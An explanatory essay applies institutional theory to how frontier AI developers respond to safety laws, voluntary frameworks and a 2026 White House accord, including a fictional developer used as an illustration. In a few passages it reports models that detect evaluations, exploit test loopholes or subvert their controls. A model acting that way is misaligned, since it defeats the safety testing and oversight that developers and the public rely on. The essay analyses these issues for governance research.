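# How frontier AI developers respond to safety rules and expectations

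## What are frontier developers asked to do, and why would a company answer strategically?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or ones close to them. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Since 2023, governments, critics and some of the companies' own employees have pressed them to test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, report accidents and hold back any model they cannot make safe. The law requires some of this. Much of the rest consists of public promises by the companies, which carry no legal penalty of their own.

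Institutional theory, a branch of sociology, deals with how organisations respond to outside demands of this kind. A company that faces a rule can obey it or break it, but it can also bargain over the terms, adopt it only on paper, or work to get it rewritten. In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver sorted these responses into five types: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Researchers call them strategic responses. "Strategic" implies only that the company has a choice, so obeying in full also counts.

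### The demands

Demands on frontier developers come from voluntary commitments, from binding law and from public criticism. A voluntary commitment is a public promise without a legal penalty of its own. Public criticism has no fixed text at all, and its force lies in what it can do to a company's standing. The main written demands, in order of date, are these:

- July 2023: at the White House, seven companies promise to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
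- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework, a policy on testing for catastrophic risks and on what follows when a model crosses a threshold; OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow within a year.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish such frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with duties for providers of general-purpose models from August 2025 and a Code of Practice that they can sign to show compliance.
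- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, which obliges large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents from January 2027.
- September 2026: six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump.

The Joint Commitment is a four-point plan signed by the five developers named above and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls function, and to form a board committee that reviews the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls should monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment,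 meaning roughly whether it does what its developers intend. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

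Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them earlier, so signing the accord is weak evidence that a company will do anything new. An auditor's report that made a company change its controls would be much better evidence. The promises could still become binding, since the accord allows that the steps might one day become law.

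Critics wanted more than this. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust and pointed to recent hacking incidents. Critics can also sue. Duball reports that an advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI after the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit alleges that the breach violated a computer-fraud statute.

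### Efficiency and legitimacy

Organisation theorists long explained offices, rules and procedures by their usefulness. A firm sets up a department, for example, because it helps to coordinate the work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, thought this explanation left out a good deal. Researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules, left decisions unimplemented and evaluated themselves vaguely, yet formal structures still spread. Meyer and Rowan therefore described a second way to survive, besides efficiency. An organisation that adopts the structures its society regards as proper gains legitimacy, the general belief that it is acting properly. Legitimacy brings money, staff and customers, and it protects the organisation from hostile questions.

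They called the beliefs about proper structure myths, meaning prescriptions that people take to be the rational way to reach a goal, whether or not anyone has checked that they work in the case at hand. A myth in this sense can be true. In one of their examples, from workplace safety, a large building needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because an owner without signs risks a charge of negligence and, at the extreme, closure by the state. The signs may well stop some people from smoking, but they protect the owner even if they don't.

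Organisations depend more on legitimacy when outsiders find it harder to judge what they produce. Meyer and Rowan described a continuum from organisations whose products customers can inspect, where efficiency often determines success, to those whose output is "difficult to appraise", where customers must rely on trust. They observed that a buyer can examine a car and a court can condemn it, but legal action cannot so easily discredit a high-school graduate.

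Frontier developers seem to sit at both ends of this continuum. Customers find out within days whether a model writes good code, but they can hardly tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, or deceive its operators in some rare situation. Competition therefore pushes developers fairly well to make models useful, while customers have to take safety far more on trust.

The two routes to survival often conflict, which gives a company reason to think about how it answers. Spending that earns legitimacy adds nothing to immediate output. General rules fit particular cases badly, and different authorities make incompatible demands. A developer that spends another month on testing may gain trust but lose customers to a rival. Meyer and Rowan found a flaw in each of the obvious solutions. An organisation that resists the rules loses a source of support, while one that conforms rigidly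 and cuts its outside ties soon disappoints the people it deals with. Openly admitting that the rules do not fit the work destroys the legitimacy they conferred, and promising future reform concedes that the present arrangement is wrong. In their account, the stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the formal structure and lets daily work diverge from it.

### Three pressures toward similarity

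If every developer needs legitimacy from the same public, they should come to resemble one another. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, reprinted from 1983) named three processes that produce such resemblance: coercive, mimetic and normative. The definitions below follow *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of later research.

Coercive pressure comes from the state or another powerful party that can punish refusal. California's SB 53 is a clear case. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, use independent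 evaluators, secure unreleased weights and govern their internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, so the fine alone gives a large developer only a modest reason to comply. The prospect of a public case brought by the state attorney general may be a stronger reason.

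Under mimetic pressure, an organisation that does not know what works copies a peer that looks successful or influential. Safety frameworks are a plausible example, since no developer had a proven method for managing catastrophic risk when Anthropic published the first one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 alone. Imitation could explain this, but so could the promise sixteen companies had made at Seoul to write such documents, and the requirements that a few jurisdictions were starting to impose.

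Normative pressure comes from shared ideas of what is right. It often spreads through professions, because people with the same training bring the same standards to whichever firm hires them. A security engineer, for example, has a view of what a competent test looks like before any law defines one. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the Hugging Face hack, and that the company ignored them. If the report is right, staff exerted this kind of pressure but did not get the company to act on their concerns. SB 53 gives such pressure some legal backing by forbidding retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requiring large developers to keep an anonymous channel for those reports.

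The theory has weaker support than its fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that after three decades of studies it is still hard to say how well the evidence supports the claim that organisations grow alike, because researchers measured similarity in so many different ways. They cite work by Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, which found that British public organisations largely complied with institutional pressure but converged much less on a common practice. A dozen AI developers could likewise have similar-looking safety frameworks and still differ in practice. Another of their examples is more hopeful, because it shows that formal changes can precede practical ones as well as replace them. Edelman's 1992 study of American equal-employment law found that employers changed their formal structures first and their practices afterwards, although they had considerable influence over what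 counted as compliance.

### Substantive and ceremonial practice

Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, uses legitimacy in two senses: people may perceive that an organisation meets their expectations, or it may actually meet them. A similar distinction applies to safety work. Substantive practice is safety work that changes what a company trains, releases, secures or withholds, and that requires the company to give something up. Ceremonial practice is safety activity that mainly affects how people see the company. A single activity can be partly both, as when an audit reassures investors and also forces a repair.

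Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence that ceremonial action creates is "in no way fraudulent", since people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. A safety team that exists mainly for display may still catch a real fault.

Outsiders cannot observe a company's sincerity, but they can look at what it gave up for a safety activity, whether the activity changed a decision, and whether anyone outside the company can verify the evidence. On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues report. The change was publicly visible, and halting a rollout normally costs revenue, though no figure is public. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the reason, and the timing does not establish its motive. Safety concerns also changed releases in 2025.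 Bengio and colleagues found that several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

By the same tests, a published framework proves little on its own. It costs little to write compared with a training run, it may not have changed any decision, and readers can check the text much more easily than the conduct it describes.

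### Why AI is a hard case

Outsiders see far more of a developer's documents than of its training runs. Even SB 53, a law meant to increase transparency, relies largely on documents. The public can read a large developer's framework and its transparency report for each new model. Incident reports go to a state office, which will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting by January 2027. Readers of those summaries could learn that a developer lost control of a model or caught it subverting its controls, but not which developer.

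Better access would be of limited help because the measures themselves are poor. A safety test gives useful information if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A developer can therefore run every test it promised and publish every result without knowing how safe its model is.

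Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares frontier models that detect evaluation and adjust their behaviour with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret. A court could order disclosure, and any reviewer with statistical training could then assess the tool. Rost argues that with such a frontier model, even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem. He rates six governance arrangements, and treats the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, but his argument about disclosure does not depend on them. He concedes that six cases cannot show whether oversight weakens because the models are so capable, or because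 the arrangements around the most capable models happen to be the weakest.

Poor measures of safety hurt careful developers as well as careless ones. A company that spends heavily on safety has trouble proving that the spending achieved anything, and a rival with a well-written document may look just as responsible. Poor measures also discourage inspection. Meyer and Rowan observed that government agencies and accrediting bodies often take an organisation's credentials at face value, because close inspection threatens the trust everyone relies on. Trump gave a more practical reason for leaving the companies to police themselves. He told reporters at the White House that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them.

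## What kinds of response can a company give?

A company has a good deal of freedom in how it responds to outsiders who can hardly inspect its work. Early institutional theory paid little attention to that freedom. Fernández-Alles and Valle-Cabrera's *Reconciling institutional theory with organizational theories* (2006) describes how the early theory saw organisations as passively giving in to pressure from the state and the professions, and getting social support in return. Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) combined institutional theory with resource dependence theory, which studies how organisations handle their reliance on whoever controls the money, materials or permits they need. In her account, organisations want both approval and control over their own decisions, and how far they conform depends on who is asking, what they ask for and how much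 force backs the request.

### Five strategies, fifteen tactics

Oliver ordered her five strategies from least to most resistance and gave each of them three tactics.

| Strategy | Tactic | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Habit | Follows a norm it takes for granted |
| | Imitate | Copies an organisation that looks successful or proper |
| | Comply | Knowingly obeys the rule |
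| Compromise | Balance | Trades off the expectations of several audiences |
| | Pacify | Does the minimum and works to placate whoever is pressing |
| | Bargain | Negotiates for concessions |
| Avoidance | Conceal | Hides non-conformity behind an appearance of conformity |
| | Buffer | Shields its core work from inspection |
| | Escape | Leaves the activity or the place where the rule applies |
| Defiance | Dismiss | Disregards the rule |
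| | Challenge | Openly contests the rule |
| | Attack | Denounces the people or bodies behind the rule |
| Manipulation | Co-opt | Brings critics or rule-makers inside |
| | Influence | Works to change the rule, or the public's idea of what is proper |
| | Control | Gains power over the body that sets or applies the rule |

Decoupling, the gap between formal structure and daily work that Meyer and Rowan described, belongs here under concealment.

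Some of the labels sound more damning than they should. Manipulation includes ordinary lobbying, whether a company campaigns for a stricter law or a weaker one. Defiance can be sincere. *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* describes Canadian addiction agencies for women where some staff, rightly or wrongly, openly disputed recommended practices that clashed with their beliefs about recovery. Acquiescence doesn't guarantee safety either, since a company can faithfully obey a rule that does no good.

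### One rule, answered five ways

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Larkfield, a fictional developer, has promised in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with each new model before release. A rival then announces a launch date, and Larkfield's sales staff want to release their model first.

If Larkfield acquiesces, it gives the testers the model, waits four weeks and then releases it, and the testers confirm the dates. The three tactics leave slightly different evidence. If Larkfield was already running four-week tests years before the law, that suggests habit. A framework that repeats a rival's paragraphs suggests imitation. A new testing programme that starts when the law takes effect, and cites it, looks like deliberate compliance.

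When Larkfield compromises, it usually leaves part of its duty visibly unmet and does not deny it. It might ask the regulator to accept two weeks of testing before release and two after (bargaining). It might release the model to a few business customers while the testers finish, so that the sales staff and the testers each get part of what they want (balancing). Or it might write the most minimal framework the law permits and invite officials to many friendly briefings (pacifying).

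Avoidance is much harder to see. Larkfield could send the testers an earlier, weaker version of the model and report a completed four-week test. Until a tester or an employee talked, outsiders would see the same framework, test and release date as under full compliance. Larkfield could also buffer itself from scrutiny by giving the regulator a contact office that has no say over releases, or by binding the testers to secrecy. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a real example of such secrecy in a dispute over data centres, *Peculiar v. Diode Ventures*, where the company required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected representatives from telling residents the details of the projects. Finally, Larkfield could escape the duty by withdrawing from the jurisdiction or, if the duty covers only released models, by keeping the model for internal use.

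Defiance is easy to recognize. Larkfield might let the deadline pass without publishing anything, or sue to overturn the law, or its chief executive might tell reporters that the regulator is incompetent. If a scheme is voluntary, like the EU Code of Practice, a company can decline to sign and explain why.

Manipulation means trying to influence the rules or the people who write and judge them, so the company's own framework may have nothing wrong with it. Larkfield offers a prominent critic a seat on its safety board. Its lobbyists try to get "follow" replaced by "take into account" in the rules. Or it pays for the standards body that will decide what counts as an adequate test, and it picks half the members.

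### When companies resist

Oliver proposed ten conditions, grouped under five headings, that make resistance more or less likely. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), a blog post about her paper, covers all ten. The table words each condition so that it makes resistance more likely.

| Heading | Predictor | Resistance is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: why the pressure exists | Legitimacy | Conforming would earn little approval |
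| | Efficiency | Conforming would bring little economic benefit |
| Constituents: who exerts it | Multiplicity | Several parties make conflicting demands |
| | Dependence | The organisation depends little on those parties |
| Content: what they ask for | Consistency | The demand conflicts with the organisation's own goals |
| | Constraint | The demand takes away much freedom to decide |
| Control: how they enforce it | Coercion | The law puts little force behind the demand |
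| | Diffusion | Few organisations have adopted the practice voluntarily |
| Context: the surroundings | Uncertainty | The future is fairly predictable |
| | Interconnectedness | Organisations in the field have few ties to one another |

Weak coercion is one reason to expect frontier developers to resist. The Joint Commitment has no announced means of enforcement, and SB 53's fines are small. Another reason is that developers face conflicting demands and can't satisfy all of them. Customers and investors want the next model soon, critics want it later, and a government may want both a safe model and a lead over other countries.

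High uncertainty has the opposite effect. Oliver expected organisations that cannot predict what will happen to give up some of their illusions of control and copy one another, as developers may have done when safety frameworks spread.

These three conditions suggest that developers imitate one another in visible practices, such as publishing a framework, but compromise or avoid when a promise becomes expensive to keep. Open defiance should be rarer. According to *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings*, organisations openly dismiss a demand when they are confident of keeping their outside support. A developer that needs scarce researchers and government customers can't be sure of that. This is only an inference from the directions in the table. Oliver's hypotheses give no weights, so we can't use them to tell which condition prevails when two point opposite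 ways.

The predictors are more useful when applied to a particular duty than to a company as a whole. Protecting model weights from theft also protects the company's most valuable property, so the efficiency predictor suggests that the company is more likely to comply. Reporting an incident does some harm to a developer's reputation but leaves it free to run its business. A duty to withhold a finished model takes away the developer's most important decision, and usually the revenue too. The same developer, facing the same regulator, should therefore protect its weights readily and resist the withholding rule far more. Researchers could check this, and finding no such difference would count against the theory.

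*Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* disputes two of the ten. If a practice spreads voluntarily, a company that declines it faces little punishment, so wide adoption may not produce conformity. Uncertainty may also encourage novelty as well as copying. The post suggests, without offering data, that organisations imitate at first and experiment if the uncertainty lasts, which could reconcile the two views. Developers have now faced this uncertainty for more than three years since the first framework, long enough for its effect to have changed if the suggestion is right.

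Close ties between frontier developers can spread a weaker safety practice as easily as a stronger one. Developers recruit from one another and watch one another closely, and by Oliver's reasoning this interconnectedness favours conformity. But a developer that copies a rival's relaxed safeguards conforms to its peers and still resists its critics.

The predictors also leave out who is applying the pressure. *Feeling the Squeeze* (Voinea and van Kranenburg, 2018) surveyed multinational companies in the Netherlands and divided their political activity into one-off reactions, such as lobbying on a single issue or holding a press conference, and long-term efforts to build relationships. Pressure from regulators and standards agencies was associated mainly with one-off reactions, while pressure from politicians, interest groups and the media was associated mainly with relationship-building. A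 developer might therefore fight a regulator over one clause while building relationships with the legislators who wrote it. The Netherlands has a strong tradition of negotiation between business and government, so the pattern may not hold in the United States.

### Evidence from AI start-ups

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, applied Oliver's typology to AI companies, but only very small ones. They interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American start-ups, which had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond their second major round of venture funding. Seven of the 23 worked in health care and six in business analytics. They asked how each company raised money, built its models and dealt with regulation, then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

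The interviewees spoke much more warmly about privacy rules than about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States. Most welcomed privacy rules, which matched their belief in personal autonomy, and some had adopted privacy protections before any strict law applied to them. But several called the FDA's process for AI products burdensome, inconsistent or unscientific, and some looked for loopholes or worked in regulatory grey areas. Even so, they accepted that patients needed protection, and one said customers trusted FDA approval more than statistics.

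Winecoff and Watkins conclude that companies take up a rule more fully when it fits the values of their field. They also offer another possible explanation, which is that privacy rules apply to everyone in much the same way, while FDA approval varies from case to case and takes expertise and money that a start-up lacks. Their interviews cannot separate the two explanations. Studying frontier developers could help, because they have plenty of money and lawyers. If cost was the whole problem, these companies should comply about equally with rules that fit their field's values and rules that don't. If values matter, they should still comply more fully with the rules that fit.

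Oliver predicts that legal coercion provokes less resistance than voluntary norms do, as the table above shows, but Winecoff and Watkins attribute the opposite prediction to her. We can learn little about coercion by comparing privacy law with FDA approval, because both are legally binding. The comparison is more relevant to consistency, meaning how well a demand fits the organisation's own goals.

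More surprisingly, the study also found that the work entrepreneurs concealed from investors was often more rigorous than the work they presented. The entrepreneurs thought "AI" was a vague marketing term but used it because investors expected it. One described switching from top-3 to top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere among a model's five best guesses, so that the reported figure would begin with a nine. Yet many of the same people curated their data and tested their models carefully. Critics of frontier developers' safety frameworks usually worry about the reverse, that a careful document hides careless work, but the study shows that a company's practice can also be more careful than its presentation suggests.

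The authors did not intend their sample to represent AI start-ups in general, and they say they did not reach the point where further interviews stop yielding new themes. The study also predates the White House commitments and the first safety frameworks. The companies it covers mostly adapted models that others had trained, so rules on catastrophic risk would hardly have affected them.

Two later studies examine responses to the EU AI Act. Kahdan, Hartwich and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Uncertain Waters*, observed more than 400 actors over two years in the run-up to the Act and identified four strategies: circumvent, comply, compromise and control. These correspond roughly to four of Oliver's types. Open defiance is missing, perhaps because nobody can break a law that is not yet in force. During the Act's early enforcement, Ros-Galvez examined seven firms that integrate AI for the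 EU market and found that legal and professional pressure led them to do more than the Act required. This result is hopeful, but it relies on self-reports from only seven firms. Neither study singles out frontier developers.

### Where the typology struggles

Many of the tactics depend on intent, which outsiders rarely know. Concealment, for example, means disguising something, but a developer whose tests fall short of its framework may instead have made a mistake or be short of staff. Winecoff and Watkins could identify concealment because the entrepreneurs told them, in confidence, why they used the word "AI", and someone working from published documents doesn't have that information.

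Even with interviews, it can be hard to tell which strategy a response belongs to. Winecoff and Watkins classified founders' choice of crowdfunding over venture capital as defiance, because these founders rejected the dominant way to fund a start-up. The interviews fit escape just as well, because the founders moved to a source of money where venture capitalists' demands did not reach them.

A developer's safety practices can also drift gradually. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from a theory about organisations that slowly come to accept departures from their own standards because nothing bad has followed so far. A developer might loosen its testing release by release in this way without anyone choosing to evade a rule, and the result could look exactly like avoidance from outside. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it states that its historical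 cases do not establish that this is happening in AI companies. Drift is still a serious alternative to explaining every lapse as a strategy.

Companies also use several tactics at once, so a single label for a company would leave most of them out. The start-up founders who concealed their methods from some investors also advertised their scientific references to attract better-informed customers, and Winecoff and Watkins counted this advertising as defiance of marketing convention. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* found that organisations combined tactics within a single dispute. Some made exceptions for individual complainants while resisting any audit of the whole system, and one appealed against a fine while continuing the practice that had led to it. In Oliver's terms, the exceptions are attempts to pacify and the appeal is a challenge.

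Conflicting demands are a more serious problem for Oliver's framework, which treats them as a reason for resistance but gives little guidance about which kind will follow. Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos addressed this gap in *When Worlds Collide* (2010). They argued that the response also depends on whether the conflict concerns goals or only the means of reaching them, and on whether groups inside the organisation support the competing demands. A disagreement over means leaves room for compromise. When the disagreement is over goals and each side has powerful supporters inside, the organisation may become paralysed or even break apart, an outcome that Oliver's five strategies don't include.

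The distinction between conflicts over means and conflicts over goals fits frontier developers rather well. A company and its critics may agree that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon but disagree about how long to test it, which is a conflict over means. Whether the company should build a more powerful model at all is a conflict over goals, and its own employees may be on both sides. Oliver's framework treats the company as a single actor, which makes disagreements among employees hard to see.

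da Silva and Rossoni (2024), in *How Professional and Market Logics … Affect Hospital Accreditation Compliance*, used the same distinction in four Brazilian hospitals. They interviewed auditors, managers, doctors and nurses, and watched the work on site. Disputes over means tended to end with the hospital tailoring the accredited procedures, often by dividing tasks between doctors and nurses. Disputes over goals, between professionals and profit-minded executives, obstructed accreditation and led to non-compliance. Four hospitals are few, but the direction agrees with Pache and Santos.

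Oliver's categories may not suit voluntary schemes. Accreditation in Brazil is optional, and in their hospital study da Silva and Rossoni found the categories a poor fit where the state applies so little pressure. They replaced the five strategies with conformity, customisation and non-conformity. These three categories are easier to apply, but they cover only what a hospital did with the standard. An AI developer can also try to rewrite the standard, as Larkfield's lobbyists did, so dropping Oliver's manipulation category would leave out a good part of its behaviour.

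### Classifying acts

Most of these difficulties become manageable if analysts classify a company's acts rather than its character or motives. The analyst first records one demand, including its wording, source and effective date. The analyst then selects one dated act that others can verify and determines how it affected the demand.

| Type | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Acquiescence | The company does what the demand asks, and the evidence covers its conduct as well as its documents |
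| Compromise | It openly does only part of what the demand asks, or negotiates over the terms |
| Avoidance | It leaves the demand unmet without acknowledging this, or moves beyond the demand's reach |
| Defiance | It openly refuses or contests the demand, or leaves it unmet after someone has publicly identified the specific failure |
| Manipulation | It acts on the rule, the rule-makers or public standards, and not on its own conduct |

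When a company has published a framework but nobody can tell whether it follows the framework, the correct entry is "published, conduct unknown". There isn't enough evidence to call the case acquiescence, which would credit the company just for what it wrote, or avoidance, which would assume wrongdoing.

The line between avoidance and defiance has to rest on what the company says and when. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents, draws a similar line. Its category of avoidance covers silence, material delay or deliberate non-disclosure of a known harm, while denial is an active public rejection of responsibility or of the harm itself. Outsiders can observe silence and delay, but they need an internal message or a witness to show that a company knew of a harm or deliberately withheld it. The test in the table therefore uses public notice. A missed deadline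 counts as avoidance at first, because it could be an oversight. If the company still does nothing after a regulator has named the failure, it clearly knows about the failure, and its inaction counts as defiance.

Researchers can assess a company's motive later, as a separate finding with its own evidence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* cites the public accounts of former safety and governance staff, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, as one source. They saw things that documents don't show, although people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. The paper also proposes coding whether each successive change to a safety framework tightened or loosened it, and comparing these changes with competitive events and safety incidents. If companies loosened their frameworks mainly after rivals' launches, that would suggest that competition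 played a part, though it would not prove what any one executive was thinking.

Two reported acts by OpenAI show how the rule works. The company reportedly halted a rollout in September 2026 over safety concerns. If those concerns involved one of its own risk thresholds, the halt would count as acquiescence to the Seoul promise, and the White House meeting the next day would not change that. Without that detail, it is unclear whether the halt was connected to the promise. OpenAI also reportedly ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity. Those warnings were a different demand, from professionals inside the company, and ignoring them was avoidance if the report is accurate.

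## How can a safety rule exist on paper without changing practice?

A company can adopt a safety rule and carry on as before, which researchers call policy–practice decoupling. It can also follow the rule exactly without making anything safer, which they call means–ends decoupling. Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling dealt mostly with the first kind. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers' focus on the first kind had obscured the second, which they thought had become more common and more consequential. The two need different remedies, because an inspector can catch a developer that skips a required test but will learn little about whether the test is any good by watching the developer run it.

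### Two gaps

In *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a review of 60 articles, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) report that policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy but doesn't follow it, is more common where nobody monitors or evaluates compliance or punishes violations. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, announces that it won't release any model without written approval from a safety committee. In a busy quarter, the product staff label two large updates "minor" and release them without asking. Outsiders never see the release log, so Larkfield still gets credit for having the committee.

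Real companies have done something similar with fairness testing, which checks whether a model treats groups of people differently. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a handful of studies from finance, human resources and health care. In these studies, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment, but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

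In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose Larkfield wants to know whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and its framework prescribes a multiple-choice biology exam with a danger threshold of 80 per cent. Staff test the right model on time and publish its score of 71 per cent. An inspector would find every step in order. But if novices mostly fail at the laboratory work, the exam measures the wrong thing, and a model that scores 71 could still be good at explaining why an experiment went wrong. The model might also recognise the exam and behave differently.

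Bromley and Powell argue that organisations move from the first gap to the second because demands for transparency and accountability have made an ignored policy look like a moral failure. Organisations now put more of their policies into practice, including those with little connection to results. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) lists the conditions that Bromley and Powell thought favourable to means–ends decoupling: outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and the organisation answers to audiences with different ideas of what is rational. Frontier developers seem to meet all three conditions. Nobody can measure safety well, some employees joined because they worry about AI, and investors and governments judge the companies by different standards.

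Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to grow more complex, to reform themselves perpetually and to divert resources from their core goals. Safety frameworks do change often, but a revision can also mean that a company has learned something, and only comparing the clauses of the old and new versions can show whether it has. The diversion of resources is a more immediate worry, because a tester who spends a month completing templates for a weak evaluation has a month less to design a better one.

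It is easy to accuse a company of means–ends decoupling because so few AI safety practices have a proven effect. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers of corporate responsibility to study what company programmes achieve as well as whether companies carry them out. For AI, researchers could compare a developer's pre-release test results with what users later managed to do with the model. Without such a comparison, the concern that a test may not measure the danger is a reason for doubt but not yet a finding.

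### How companies come to define compliance

One might expect courts to close the first gap, since they can compel a company to show what it did. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman explained why they often don't. Her case was American employment law, and her argument runs in steps:

1. The law is vague. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but told them little about how to comply.
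2. Employers fill the gap. They set up compliance offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and the people who run these decide in practice what the law means.
3. The structures spread from employer to employer, and people inside the organisations start to regard them as compliance itself.
4. Judges meet the same structures in case after case and begin to accept them as evidence that the employer treated people fairly.

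In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues use the term legal endogeneity for the process by which organisations shape part of the meaning of the laws that regulate them. The result is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation's structures satisfy the law whether or not they change any decision about hiring or pay.

The last step has some statistical support. In a representative sample of federal employment opinions from the 35 years after the Act, employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the mere presence of such structures as a sign of fair treatment. This is a correlation, and judges may have looked less closely at cases that were weak anyway. But the pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, so hostility to civil rights claims probably doesn't explain it.

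The law professor Ari Waldman extended the argument to privacy. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises his example from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company may process personal data only if it has at least one of six justifications, one of which is the company's own "legitimate interests". The law does little to define these interests, so the company's lawyers and compliance staff get the first chance to do so.

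Waldman also described in more detail how judges first merely mention a company's privacy structures, later call them relevant to whether the company complied, and eventually defer to them. In his account, privacy staff may believe in their work, but companies limit their contact with product teams, so much of what they produce is documentation.

AI law leaves similar openings. SB 53, for example, lets large developers choose much of their own method for assessing catastrophic risk. Deng and colleagues suggest that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in responsible AI work, the industry's name for efforts to make AI fair, transparent and safe. For frontier developers the theory is still a prediction, because SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year and courts have had little time to defer to developers' frameworks. It would be good evidence for the theory if a court ruled that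 a developer took reasonable care because it had a framework, without examining the quality of the developer's tests.

More precise law would not necessarily solve the problem. If California had written one particular biology exam into SB 53, Larkfield could not redefine its duty, but it might have to keep running the exam long after everyone knew it measured the wrong thing. Vague rules invite symbolic compliance, but making them precise can lock in a means–ends gap. Deng and colleagues favour a middle course, in which companies must justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

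### Gaps that nobody planned

Edelman's and Waldman's accounts don't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, but in both the company benefits from the gap between rules and practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a gap that benefits nobody. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She attributed the launch partly to structural secrecy, meaning that hierarchy, specialisation and reporting procedures keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Reports lost detail as they moved up, and the safety officials depended for information on the people they were supposed to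 check.

The same could happen at an AI company. An evaluator might write forty pages on a model and note on page 31 that the team had too little time to draw out its full abilities. A manager condenses the report to two pages, and the executives see a slide that reads "below threshold". The company then releases a model it has not properly tested, even though everyone has done their job.

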